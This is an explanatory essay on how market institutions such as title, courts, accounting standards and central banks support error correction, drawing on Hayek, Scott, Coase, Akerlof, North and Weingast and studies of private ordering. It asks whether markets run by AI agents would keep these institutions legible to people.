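# The human-readable institutions that markets depend on, and whether AI-run markets would keep them

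## How prices correct errors and which institutions they rely on

Market institutions are the designed rules and organizations within which people trade: property rights, contract law, courts, accounting standards, disclosure rules and central banks. Legislators, judges and professional bodies wrote most of these rules down, and someone with the right training can read them and work out how they apply to a case.

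Nobody designs the pattern of prices and output in an economy or has a full picture of it, yet it tends to move away from mistakes. Economists have argued for a century about how much of that tendency depends on the market's institutions. The question now matters in practice because of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps, including making transactions, with little human direction. In an AI-run market, these agents would make most of the decisions to buy, sell, lend, price and contract, whoever owned them. Whether that market would keep the institutions, and keep them in a form people can read, depends on what the institutions do.

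### A firm that makes too many bicycles

A hypothetical firm makes bicycles at a cost of $200 each. Its managers expect to sell 100,000 this year at $250. To cover the $20 million cost, the owners put in $6 million and a bank lends $14 million. But at $250 the shops want only 70,000. To sell all 100,000, the firm has to cut its price to $160, and it takes in $16 million. The bank gets its $14 million back (ignoring interest), and the owners have $2 million left.

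That loss limits how much the firm can produce next year. If the bank keeps lending in the same proportion to the owners' stake, the firm can raise about $6.7 million, enough for some 33,000 bicycles. Steel and labour that would have gone into surplus bicycles go into something else. A rival who was planning a bicycle factory sees a price of $160, below the cost of production, and invests elsewhere. The correction may well overshoot, since the shops would have bought 70,000 bicycles at $250. But then bicycles become scarce, the price rises, and anyone who can make more of them for $200 can earn a profit.

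The classic explanation of why this works comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes scarcer, because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has been lost. Its price rises, and users of tin use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and the effects spread to other markets. Most of these people never learn which of the two causes made tin scarcer, and Hayek thought it "very significant" that they don't need to. In Hayek's account, tin users act as one market because each knows a little and their knowledge overlaps, even though no one sees the whole market. A planner could not simply collect what they know, because much of it concerns a particular place and moment, and statisticians have to discard those details to produce totals.

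Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that their adjustments are perfect. Even this requires that the people who made the mistake bear the loss and that others can find out about it. Both happened without comment in the bicycle example because the institutions were all in place.

### The same firm with an institution missing

The first institution to remove is title, meaning legally recognised ownership. The bank lent $14 million because it could seize and sell the bicycles if the firm failed. That right is worth something only if the bank can establish that the firm owns the bicycles and has not already pledged them to somebody else. Without title, the firm has nothing to pledge, and a careful bank will lend only to people its managers know. The owners can still make 30,000 bicycles with their own $6 million, which at least rules out this year's mistake. But it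 becomes hard to move capital out of a mistake and even harder to invest it elsewhere, because few people will buy a failed firm's machines if a stranger may claim them, and the rival with a better use for the money can't borrow either.

In the next case, the market has title again but no courts. The firm sells to shops on credit, with payment due in 90 days. If no court will order a shop to pay, the shop can sell the bicycles and keep the money. The firm's losses then depend heavily on how many of its customers cheat, and a well-run firm can fail while a badly run one with honest customers survives. Sellers protect themselves by demanding cash or dealing only with people they trust, so the market shrinks. Reputation and private arbitration can partly replace courts, but people have long disputed how much.

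Accounts matter because managers have some freedom to choose when to report a loss. Suppose the year ends with 60,000 bicycles sold at $160 and 40,000 still in the warehouse. The true loss is $4 million, as before, because the unsold stock would fetch $6.4 million. If an accounting standard forbids the firm to value stock above what it would fetch, the firm must report the whole $4 million. Without that standard, the managers can value the 40,000 bicycles at the $8 million they cost and report a loss of $2.4 million, or value them at the $250 each they still hope to get and report a loss of $400,000. Even honest managers can do this if they are too hopeful about future sales. The bank then renews the loan, the firm makes another 100,000 bicycles, and the mistake lasts two or three years instead of one.

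Good accounts help a lender only if the lender can see them, which is why disclosure rules require firms to publish them. Suppose the bicycle firm has a sound competitor, and that 10% of firms like the bicycle firm fail in a year, compared with 2% of firms like the competitor. The two kinds are equally common, and a failed firm repays nothing. A lender who can tell them apart breaks even by charging the sound firm about 2% interest and the weak one about 11%. A lender who can't has to charge both about 6.4%. On a loan of $14 million, the sound firm then pays roughly $600,000 a year too much, while the weak firm borrows too cheaply. This leads to what economists call adverse selection, in which some sound firms stop borrowing, the remaining applicants are riskier on average, and the rate rises again.

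Without a central bank, one firm's failure can bring down others that made no mistake. When the bicycle firm fails, depositors at its bank don't know how many other borrowers might fail too, so they ask for their money back. The bank has lent that money out for months at a time, so it calls in what loans it can and renews none. The sound competitor, which relies on the bank's loans to pay for steel, then closes too. In a panic, a firm's survival depends on which bank it uses and hardly at all on demand for its products. A central bank can stop the run by lending cash to solvent banks that are short of it.

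An invented example can show what each institution does, but not how badly people would manage without it. Still, Hayek, often read as an opponent of all design, drew up a similar list in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), his attack on central planning. He wrote that competition needs "a carefully thought-out legal framework", and that recognising private property and freedom of contract is not enough, because much depends on how the law defines property in different things. He also gave legislators the task of preventing fraud, and counted money and channels of information among the institutions competition needs, some of which private enterprise can never adequately provide. Central banks fit less easily on his list. In a review essay, *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the economist Brad DeLong, who admires Hayek's knowledge argument but little else in his work, lists abolishing the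 Federal Reserve, the US central bank, among Hayek's positions.

### Legibility, and what it costs

The bank in the example is a stranger to the bicycle firm and has no local knowledge, so it relies on a register, a contract and a set of accounts. James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, called arrangements that strangers can use in this way "legible".

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott set out to explain why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, and came to think that officials wanted a population they could read. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' land, wealth or even names, so they taxed them clumsily. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land surveys let officials record varied local customs in a standard form. Scott gives an everyday example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato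 Unbound. A road in Connecticut joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well for locals but not for an ambulance dispatcher, and state maps label the road Route 77.

Traders want legibility for much the same reason as tax collectors. A cadastral map, which records the boundaries and owners of plots of land, was useless to villagers who already knew who held each plot. According to Scott, the Dutch drew such maps early because investors in drainage schemes wanted to know in advance exactly which plot of new land would be theirs. A workable definition is that a market institution is legible if a competent outsider can read it, check it and act on it. The outsider may be a person or a machine, and an institution may be legible to only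 one of them. For example, software may quickly reconcile a ledger that no judge could follow.

Scott's book is mostly a warning, though. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, all the same age, which an official could manage from tables in an office. The first planting did very well, and because the trees might take eighty years to mature, the success lasted a long time. The second did badly because the first had drawn on soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that renewed it. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production within two or three generations. Officials were tempted to simplify land tenure too. Households in some Russian villages each farmed ten or fifteen scattered strips, which spread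 their risks over different soils and microclimates. Reformers saw this as a muddle and tried to replace the strips with consolidated farms, which they could map and tax.

A legible record also shifts power towards whoever can read it. In the Mekong Delta under French rule, Vietnamese clerks and interpreters who understood the new title deeds occasionally became landlords of whole villages, where the farmers had thought they were clearing common land. Scott writes that "what was simplifying to an official was mystifying to most cultivators." This is the part of the book most relevant to AI-run markets, where machines might understand the records better than people do.

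These are case histories, and Scott admits he is tempted to interpret everything the same way. The economist Donald Boudreaux, in *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), granted that standard names destroy local knowledge but replied that they let far more people coordinate and trade. DeLong, in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), described a late Roman landlord who also headed the emperor's bureaucracy and whose armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. He argued that a state that lacks information about the countryside can't protect anyone there. In *Some Replies* (2010), Scott accepted that markets standardise by nature and that the gains in wealth may be massive. But his warning had always covered markets as well. In his view, large firms simplify as ruthlessly as states do, with the difference that for them "simplification must pay".

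### Two claims about understanding

As DeLong complained, Scott's case for local knowledge is largely Hayek's, though Scott rarely cites him. Scott disliked being associated with Hayek and denied making any case for "politically unfettered market coordination". Reamer (2024), in *Markets and Metis*, reads that denial as a sign that Scott had noticed the resemblance. Both writers hold that no one at the centre can know enough to run the whole system. People often treat this claim about the market as if it also meant that nobody needs to understand the market's institutions.

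Hayek's 1945 essay says that people constantly use rules whose meaning they do not understand, and that they stumbled on the price system without understanding that either. This gives some support to the idea that markets can work without anyone understanding their rules. His later work is more careful. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek (1964) singles out the rules of law as the ones people can deliberately shape, and adds that enforcing them takes an organisation. The chapter *Cosmos and Taxis* in his later *Law, Legislation and Liberty* goes further, arguing that an order can be spontaneous even if people designed every rule it rests on, because the outcome still depends on circumstances the designers could not know. It compares government to a factory's maintenance squad, which keeps the machinery running and leaves others to decide what to make with it. Government could not do this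 job well without understanding the rules it maintains.

A bicycle shop can rely on insolvency law without its owner ever having read it, but when the law goes wrong, somebody has to be able to read it. Prices help much less with correcting laws and standards than with correcting mistakes in selling bicycles. If an accounting standard lets firms hide losses, for example, investors value those firms using figures the standard has distorted. They may suspect a problem, but a person has to find the fault in the standard to repair it.

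Unwritten rules can also work. Hayek pointed out that people obeyed laws for hundreds of thousands of years before they could state them, and he expected law to improve more through "slow experimental piecemeal evolution" than through wholesale redesign. But he argues in *Cosmos and Taxis* that once minds differ enough, people have to put their rules into words to teach them and settle disagreements. Hayek meant human minds. AI agents trading alongside people would differ from them much more than people differ from one another, which if anything strengthens the case for written rules.

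Four views have grown up around all this:

- Markets need public institutions that people design and maintain on purpose, because traders left to themselves will not supply enough of them.
- Traders can build most of the order they need, through reputation, private rules and private enforcement.
- AI-run markets would weaken the existing institutions, because these depend on human readers and on human pace.
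- AI agents will face the same problems of trust and enforcement as human traders, and so will keep these institutions or rebuild them.

Their one disagreement is over whether those who profit from trade will, out of self-interest, supply and maintain institutions that an outsider can check. The answer may differ for people and machines, so someone can consistently believe that merchants have done this and that AI agents would not.

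## The view that markets need public, designed institutions

Much of the case for designed institutions comes from new institutional economics. The school began with the complaint that economists had explained prices in great detail but taken for granted the firms, laws and courts around them. Its members mostly share Hayek's respect for prices, but they think that trading is costly, that the law has a large effect on how costly it is, and that traders often can't supply the right law themselves.

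### What it costs to make a deal

Much production happens inside firms, where prices play little part. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager said to, not because the second department bid higher. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because they avoid the cost of using the market. A buyer in a market has to discover the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

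Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for these costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal. Coase also noticed that the longer a contract runs, the less the buyer can specify in advance what the supplier should do, so the parties leave the details open. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson worked out what follows when one party exploits those open details, a practice he called opportunism.

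Suppose the bicycle firm orders 50,000 frames of an unusual shape. The supplier must first spend $1 million on tools that are useless for anything else, and each frame then costs $40 to make. At the agreed price of $65, the supplier makes $250,000. But once the supplier has bought the tools, the bicycle firm can find fault with the frames and offer $45. The supplier does better to accept than to walk away, because $45 covers the $40 cost of making each frame, but it loses $750,000 overall. A supplier who expects this won't buy the tools. A court can help only if it can work out what the parties agreed, which is hard when they left it open. So the two firms may merge, or the bicycle firm may pay for some of the tools up front to show that it will keep its word.

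*The Problem of Social Cost*, a 1960 article that Coase (1988) reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, applies the idea of transaction costs to legal rights. In one example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the herd kept at two, so keeping the third steer means turning down $3. The rancher makes the same decision either way if bargaining costs nothing. Economists called this result the Coase theorem and wrote about it at length. This disappointed Coase, who had meant it as a first step towards studying a world where bargaining has costs.

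In that world the law matters a great deal. Suppose the third steer is worth $2 to the rancher but destroys $3 of crops, and a deal costs $2 to negotiate. If the rancher is liable, he won't keep the third steer, which is the better outcome. If he isn't liable, the farmer would have to spend at least $4 to save the crops, $2 to compensate the rancher and $2 to negotiate, so the steer stays and the two are $1 worse off in total. *Coase Minus the Coase Theorem* (Schlag, 2013) quotes Coase's later remark that once transactions are costly, the law becomes one of the main influences on how an economy performs. Even when bargaining costs nothing, somebody has to settle who holds the right at the start, because otherwise the two sides have nothing to trade.

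None of this shows that the state has to provide the law. Coase pointed out that commodity and stock exchanges, which economists often use as examples of near-perfect markets, regulate their members in great detail and settle their disputes. They can do this because the members meet in one place, deal in a narrow range of goods and would lose a lot if they were expelled. Retailers and wholesalers are scattered and have very different interests, so Coase thought that they would find it very difficult to run a private legal system and had to rely on the state's. But he also thought that economists generally overestimated the benefits of government regulation, which fallible officials carry out under political pressure and without competitors to check them.

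### When buyers cannot check quality

Some markets fail even though nobody breaks a contract. The classic demonstration is George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The adverse selection among borrowers in the bicycle example follows the same reasoning, but Akerlof's version is more extreme.

In a dollar version of Akerlof's model, used cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But only the owner knows what a particular car is worth. At a price of $15,000, the owners of cars worth up to $15,000 offer them for sale. The average car on offer is then worth $7,500 to its owner and $11,250 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $15,000. At $11,250, owners of the better cars withdraw them, the average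 value to owners falls to $5,625, and buyers will pay no more than about $8,440. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell. Across all the cars, the average is worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, so there is an average loss of $5,000 per car, including on cars whose owners would have described them honestly.

The market would not collapse completely if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did. Even crude information can repair part of the market. Suppose an inspector can tell only whether a car is worth more or less than $10,000 to its owner. The cars that pass are worth $15,000 on average to their owners and $22,500 to buyers, so all of them can sell at, say, $21,000. This works only if buyers can trust the inspector's verdict.

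Akerlof found the same pattern in Indian credit. Large city banks charged their best customers 6% to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or 50%. Someone who borrowed from a bank and lent in the village at a lower rate than the moneylender would tend to attract the worst borrowers, because a newcomer lacked the moneylender's knowledge of everyone in the village.

Traders can supply most of the remedies on Akerlof's list, such as guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains, though he warned that such private institutions tend to concentrate power. His case for a public remedy concerns health insurance for older people. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. Adverse selection drives out the healthier customers first, so there may be no company able to sell people a policy even if everyone is willing to pay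 the expected cost of their own care. Brand names don't prevent this, but a government can by requiring healthy people to stay insured.

### A state strong enough to take

The power that lets a state do what traders can't, such as force a shop to pay its debts, also lets it take the shop. Douglass North, the school's economic historian, was concerned with this problem throughout his career. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), he defined institutions as the rules of the game in a society and treated organisations, such as firms and governments, as players. Governments are a difficult case because they also enforce the rules.

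A promise from such a player is credible only if breaking it would hurt the player or be impossible. Economists call this credible commitment. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, asked what makes a king repay a loan. Part of the answer is reputation, since a king who defaults will find it harder to borrow again. Suppose he owes £100, and being able to borrow in future is worth £10 a year to him. At an interest rate of 5%, that ability is worth £200 today, so he repays. But if a war leaves him with only an even chance of surviving each year, it is worth about £10, and he defaults. Reputation therefore tends to fail in wartime, when kings borrow most.

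The early Stuart kings of England were bad borrowers even in peacetime. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10% for one year. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders then went years without interest, and the Crown cut the rate to 8% on its own authority. The lenders got their principal back in 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt.

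After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lend. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a tax by statute to pay the interest. From 1694, the new Bank of England managed the government's loan accounts, and it could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed. Lenders could read the statute to see which tax would pay their interest, instead of having to guess the king's intentions.

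North and Weingast admit that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's, so they also had to explain why Parliament didn't start seizing property itself. Part of their explanation is that spending now needed the agreement of both the Crown and Parliament, and that judges had become politically independent. They add that the ruling Whigs drew their support from merchants, who wanted the courts left alone. In their view, a constitution works only if the main parties still have reasons to keep to it after agreeing to it, and a written rule can't supply all of those reasons.

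North and Weingast's evidence is the government's debt and the interest rates it paid. The debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national output, and reached £54 million by 1720. The interest rate on selected long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% later that decade, 5% in 1721 and 3% in 1731. A borrower who wants far more money normally has to pay a higher rate, so they concluded that lenders had come to see the government as much less risky.

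Other historians and economists have disputed nearly every step. In *Constitutions and commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh (2002) found that British interest rates moved together with Dutch ones, which suggests that part of the fall had little to do with Parliament. They also found that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. The premium is a better measure of trust than the rate itself, so this is a serious problem for the original argument. It is perhaps not a fatal one, because a government that borrows many times as much may have to pay a higher premium even if lenders trust it more. Rates also depended heavily on the terms of the loan. In March 1694, under the same constitution, the government borrowed £1 million at 14% and £1.2 million at 8%.

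Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, also reports the criticism that the important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that the enforcement of property rights did not improve sharply afterwards. Cox still defends the Revolution as a turning point, but cites different constitutional reforms. So the jump in borrowing looks real, but the claim that one constitutional settlement produced cheap credit has not held up well in its original form.

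### Courts and constitutions in former colonies

England is a single case, and too much else changed there at the same time to isolate the effect of institutions, so economists have compared many countries. In *Law and Finance* (1998), Rafael La Porta and co-authors scored the laws that protect shareholders and creditors in 49 countries. They found that countries with English common law protected investors better than countries whose law descends from the French civil code. Colonial powers imposed their legal traditions on most former colonies, so a former colony's legal tradition is less likely to be a result of its later wealth.

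But British colonies differed from French and Spanish ones in more than law. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) tried to separate contracting institutions, which govern deals between ordinary citizens, from property rights institutions, which protect citizens from the government and powerful elites. Earlier work had lumped the two together. They measured the first with an index of how many formalities a court requires before someone can collect on a bounced cheque, and the second mainly with a score from one to seven for how tightly a country constrains its executive.

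Each kind of institution then needed a historical cause of its own. Legal family served for contracting. For property rights they used the death rate among early European settlers, which in some places reached 50% a year. Where Europeans could survive, they settled and built institutions that protected their own property. Where they couldn't, they were more likely to set up a regime to extract wealth from the local population, and such regimes often outlived colonial rule. The averages that Acemoglu and Johnson report for the 1990s show why the separation matters:

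| Former colonies | Court procedures to collect a commercial debt | Private credit, % of GDP | Stock market value, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English law, low settler mortality | 20 | 79 | 67 |
| English law, high settler mortality | 21 | 31 | 7 |
| French law, low settler mortality | 31 | 35 | 11 |
| French law, high settler mortality | 35 | 19 | 3 |

The high-mortality English colonies had nearly the same court procedures as the low-mortality English colonies but less than half the credit. The low-mortality French colonies had slightly more credit than the high-mortality English ones, despite more cumbersome courts.

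The full analysis, whose main version covers 51 countries, supports the same conclusion. A one-point increase on the seven-point scale of executive constraint multiplies income per head by about 2.7. A one-point increase in court formality has no detectable effect on income, investment or private credit, though it is associated with a smaller stock market. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that lenders can work around bad courts by charging more, changing the contract or lending only to people they know. Nobody can write a contract that protects them from the state, because the state decides which contracts to enforce.

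The figure of 2.7 is suspiciously large. A simple comparison of the same countries, without the historical causes, gives an income difference of about 36% per point. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute such gaps to poor measurement of institutions, which would make the simple comparison too low. The finding of no effect for courts is weaker than it sounds, because the margin of error includes a fall in income of about a third for each extra point of formality. Still, Braunfels (2016), in *Further Unbundling Institutions*, repeated the exercise on former colonies and also found no evidence that contracting institutions raise income. He found a strong effect from constraints on political elites and some evidence of an effect from property protection.

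Another problem is that the index scores a court as more formal, and so as worse, for requiring written arguments, requiring judges to give legal reasons for their decisions, and having a higher court review those decisions. These requirements cause delay, but they also make a court's work legible to people outside the case. The published reasons in one bounced-cheque case may save the next hundred creditors from having to sue, but the index misses that benefit because it measures only what one creditor goes through to collect. The study also doesn't compare countries that have courts with countries that have none. At most it shows that some extra formality did little measurable harm to growth.

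Edward Glaeser, La Porta and two colleagues made a more basic objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). They argued that settlers brought their education and skills as well as their institutions, so low settler mortality could have made a country rich through schooling. They also argued that the usual institutional scores, including the one for executive constraint, partly reflect recent governments' choices and election results instead of lasting rules. And they thought causation often runs the other way, with poor countries growing under dictators who choose good policies, then acquiring better institutions once they are richer. South Korea, which grew fast under military rule and became a democracy later, fits this well.

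Three of the four had also written *Law and Finance*, so they hardly thought that law was irrelevant. They objected to the long chain of inference from settler deaths to modern income. Acemoglu and Johnson have a good answer to a different objection, that disease itself keeps these countries poor. Malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans but had much less effect on local adults, who often had some immunity. That answer does not address the point about schooling, which comparisons of former colonies probably can't settle because settlers, schools and parliaments arrived together.

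### Land titles in Buenos Aires

A smaller study, Galiani and Schargrodsky's *Property Rights for the Poor*, avoids that difficulty by comparing neighbours. In 1981 squatters occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires. Three years later the government passed a law to expropriate the owners and give the squatters title. Some owners accepted the compensation, but others disputed the amount in Argentina's slow courts, so some squatters received titles while others nearby waited. Since the squatters had no say in which owners went to court, the study could treat the titles as almost randomly assigned.

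Families with titles invested more in their houses, had smaller households and kept their children in education longer. Galiani and Schargrodsky found that, unlike the bicycle firm's gains, these did not come through better access to credit. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto had argued, as the Inter-American Development Bank summarises it, that poor people with formal titles could pledge their land, borrow and invest the loan in a business. But a bank still has to believe that the borrower can repay, and may not want the trouble of repossessing a cheap house in a poor suburb. People who no longer fear losing their home have good reason to improve it even if no bank will lend to them.

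The titles also went out of date easily. In a follow-up paper, *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, Galiani and Schargrodsky looked at households that had been through a death, a divorce or a sale, after which someone must update the register. A large fraction had dropped out of the formal system, so the title no longer named the person with the claim to the house. A land register shows who owns what only while people keep it up to date, and for a cheap plot the paperwork may cost more than it seems worth.

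This is some of the cleanest evidence that property rights matter, and it exists because a government took land from its owners. The squatters gained security because the government used a power that owners had reason to fear.

### China, and what survives the objections

China is the hardest case for this view. If investment needs a state that has bound itself by law, most of China's growth after 1978 should not have happened. The economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades under a ruling party that no court could overrule. The constitution did not declare private property inviolable until 2004, and there was no comprehensive property law until 2007.

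One possible reply is that China had a substitute. Local governments owned many of the most successful early firms or depended on them for revenue, so officials who plundered them would have lost money themselves. North and Weingast had allowed for something like this when they wrote that a ruler can earn trust by behaving responsibly, but that this had very seldom lasted. In China it lasted for decades, though it has also proved easy to reverse. In July 2021 the government barred companies that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit, and the largest of them lost more than half their market value within days.

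China was also catching up from great poverty, which may require less of a legal system than staying rich does. Since the 1990s it has built stock exchanges, disclosure rules and commercial courts, as this view would predict for an economy in which people increasingly finance strangers. But much of the growth came before these institutions, which favours the view of Glaeser and his colleagues.

The evidence supports a narrower view than the one its supporters usually state. Investors need some assurance that those in power won't take what they build, but China's experience suggests that self-interested officials can provide this for a long time without a constitution that binds them. The case for public courts is weaker in ordinary business, because lenders and suppliers seem to find ways around bad courts. It is strongest for stock markets, where thousands of shareholders give money to managers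 they will never meet. Acemoglu and Johnson found a clear effect of contracting institutions only on stock markets. Akerlof's reasoning predicts this, because distant shareholders are least able to check what they are buying.

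## The view that traders can build their own order

Lenders and suppliers often find ways around bad courts, and some scholars think these methods amount to a legal system of their own. They call it private ordering, meaning rules and enforcement that traders supply themselves, without the state. In the boldest version of this view, merchants had working contract enforcement before public courts took it over.

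### Doing business without the contract

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin, and found that businesses used contract law surprisingly little. Buyers sent order forms with their own terms on the back, sellers replied with forms carrying different terms, and hardly anyone read either. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from four years and found that 60% to 75% had no agreed terms or no binding contract. This was a risk because the manufacturer couldn't resell packaging printed with a customer's design.

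The law entitled a seller to its lost profit when a buyer cancelled an order, but all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely if they paid the seller's major expenses. When something went wrong, they telephoned the seller. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years, and the seller wanted the next order. People at trade associations and country clubs also gossiped about firms that behaved badly.

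Macaulay called his findings tentative, and he thought contracts were sometimes useful. Firms planned large or unusual deals carefully, and they occasionally sued. In a draft of a later study, Bozovic and Hadfield also found that firms relied on informal enforcement. But these firms wrote their own contracts, took legal advice on them and amended them as the relationship went on. The later study's sample was also small.

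The legal scholar Robert Ellickson tested Coase's story of the rancher and the farmer on real ranchers. In Shasta County, California, the county board could change who was liable for damage by straying cattle, one area at a time. Coase's example implies that such a change should make no difference if bargaining is free. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) found that it made no difference to the fences, but the neighbours hadn't bargained over the new rule. Learning and enforcing the law wasn't worthwhile for such small disputes, so they ignored it and kept a mental account of who owed whom a favour.

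### Why honesty can pay

Suppose two merchants trade once a month and each gains 1 from an honest trade. A merchant who cheats gets 2 that month, but his partner never trades with him again. To compare the gain from cheating with the future trade he would lose, he needs a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a gain of 1 next month. It is less than 1 because he would prefer the money now and the relationship may end anyway.

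If a trader stays honest, his trades are worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value he places on the next trade relative to the current one. If he cheats, he gets 2 and then nothing. He therefore does at least as well by staying honest when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ must be at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9 the relationship is worth 10, so he stays honest. At 0.4 it is worth about 1.67, so he cheats. The more he could gain by cheating, the higher δ must be to keep him honest. If cheating brought in 7, δ would have to be at least 0.86. English kings faced much the same calculation, and war made them give less weight to future gains.

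This explains the salesmen and the ranchers, who kept meeting the same people. Merchants who change partners can still punish a cheat if everyone hears what he did, but in a large community they won't. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, took the extreme case, in which no two traders ever meet twice and none knows anything about another's past. Everyone then cheats. They showed that a judge with no power to enforce his decisions can put this right:

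1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If either has one, they don't trade.
2. They trade. If one cheats, the other can complain to the judge, at some cost, but only if he paid the fee beforehand.
3. If the complaint is sound, the judge awards damages, which the cheat is free not to pay.
4. If he doesn't pay, the judge records it, and future partners will learn of it when they ask.

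In one of their numerical examples, the fee is 0.5, a complaint costs 0.5, and half of any penalty is lost before it reaches the victim. Cheating brings in 2 instead of 1, so the penalty must be at least 1 to deter the cheat. A penalty of 1 gives the victim 0.5, which just covers the cost of complaining. A cheat who refuses to pay saves 1 but loses all his future trades, each worth 1 minus the fee. Counted from next month, those trades are worth 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 1 if δ is at least 0.67.

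The two merchants who knew each other needed a δ of only 0.5. Strangers need a higher δ because the fee takes half the gain from every trade, which leaves them less to lose by cheating. But without the judge they would not trade honestly at all. Each merchant would like others to pay for checking on cheats, but he has a reason to pay the fee himself, because if he doesn't, he can't complain when somebody cheats him.

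Judges can cheat too. Milgrom and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, a judge who threatens to damage an honest trader's reputation only loses business. They thought it was harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a cheat's record, and left that problem open.

### What the mechanism needs

This works only if cheats can't escape the consequences. If a cheat gains 1 by cheating and returning under a new name costs him only 0.2, cheating is profitable however long he expects to trade. The record also has to be hard to falsify. In the simple model, the δ that honesty requires rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if half of all cheats can keep their offence off the record, and to 0.8 if three-quarters can.

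Exclusion has to cover the places where the cheat wants to trade. Milgrom and colleagues noted that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and then return to the great fairs of Champagne, in France, with his rights there intact. Finally, the cheat must expect to keep trading. Ellickson gives the example of a Shasta County rancher, whom he calls Frank Ellis, who didn't much care about his neighbours' goodwill.

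Ellis let two to three thousand cattle roam over other people's land. At least eight neighbours built fences at their own expense to keep them out. Another neighbour, whose complaints had failed, seized three of the animals, and he and Ellis sued each other. The president of the local cattlemen's association said that informal pressure wouldn't work on Ellis because he hadn't been in the county long. A county official got Ellis to put up three miles of fence along a dangerous road by threatening to support a change in the law. A few months later, under growing pressure from his creditors, Ellis left the county and ordered his men to destroy that fence.

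For people, the state supplies some of these conditions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that credit rating agencies could not function without legally defined identities, and that no such system yet exists for AI agents, which may be able to change or copy their identity. It also cites a model in which cooperation among long-lived traders always breaks down if traders can manipulate their records. So AI agents may need the state to supply some of these conditions before they can build their own order.

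### Medieval merchants

The best-known examples of private ordering come from the Middle Ages, and historians disagree about them. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, many of whose letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. A merchant who shipped goods abroad had to trust an agent there to sell them and send back the money. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the law could do little to enforce such arrangements and that the traders relied on a "coalition" instead. They hired one another as agents and passed on news by letter, and an agent who cheated one of them could expect no more work from the others. Greif set this out as a formal model in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993).

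Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, replied that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. They found traders using the courts to enforce agency agreements. Some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, but it had no clear membership, a difficulty for a theory that depends on excluding people. Greif answered in 2008, in a paper subtitled "Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie", and again in 2012, maintaining that the courts had only a marginal role in keeping agents honest. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about how much the law added. Even on Greif's account, these merchants had courts but didn't use them much.

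The account of the merchant judges has held up less well. Milgrom and colleagues based their model on the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. They also drew on the "law merchant", commercial law that merchants supposedly made for themselves. Leeson and Smith (2011), in *The Law Merchant and International Trade*, even claim that international trade first took off under private law. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015), a summary of the criticism, adds that the fairs had no private judges and that each had a dedicated public court. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the whole story a myth and argues that merchants had little need for a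 special law.

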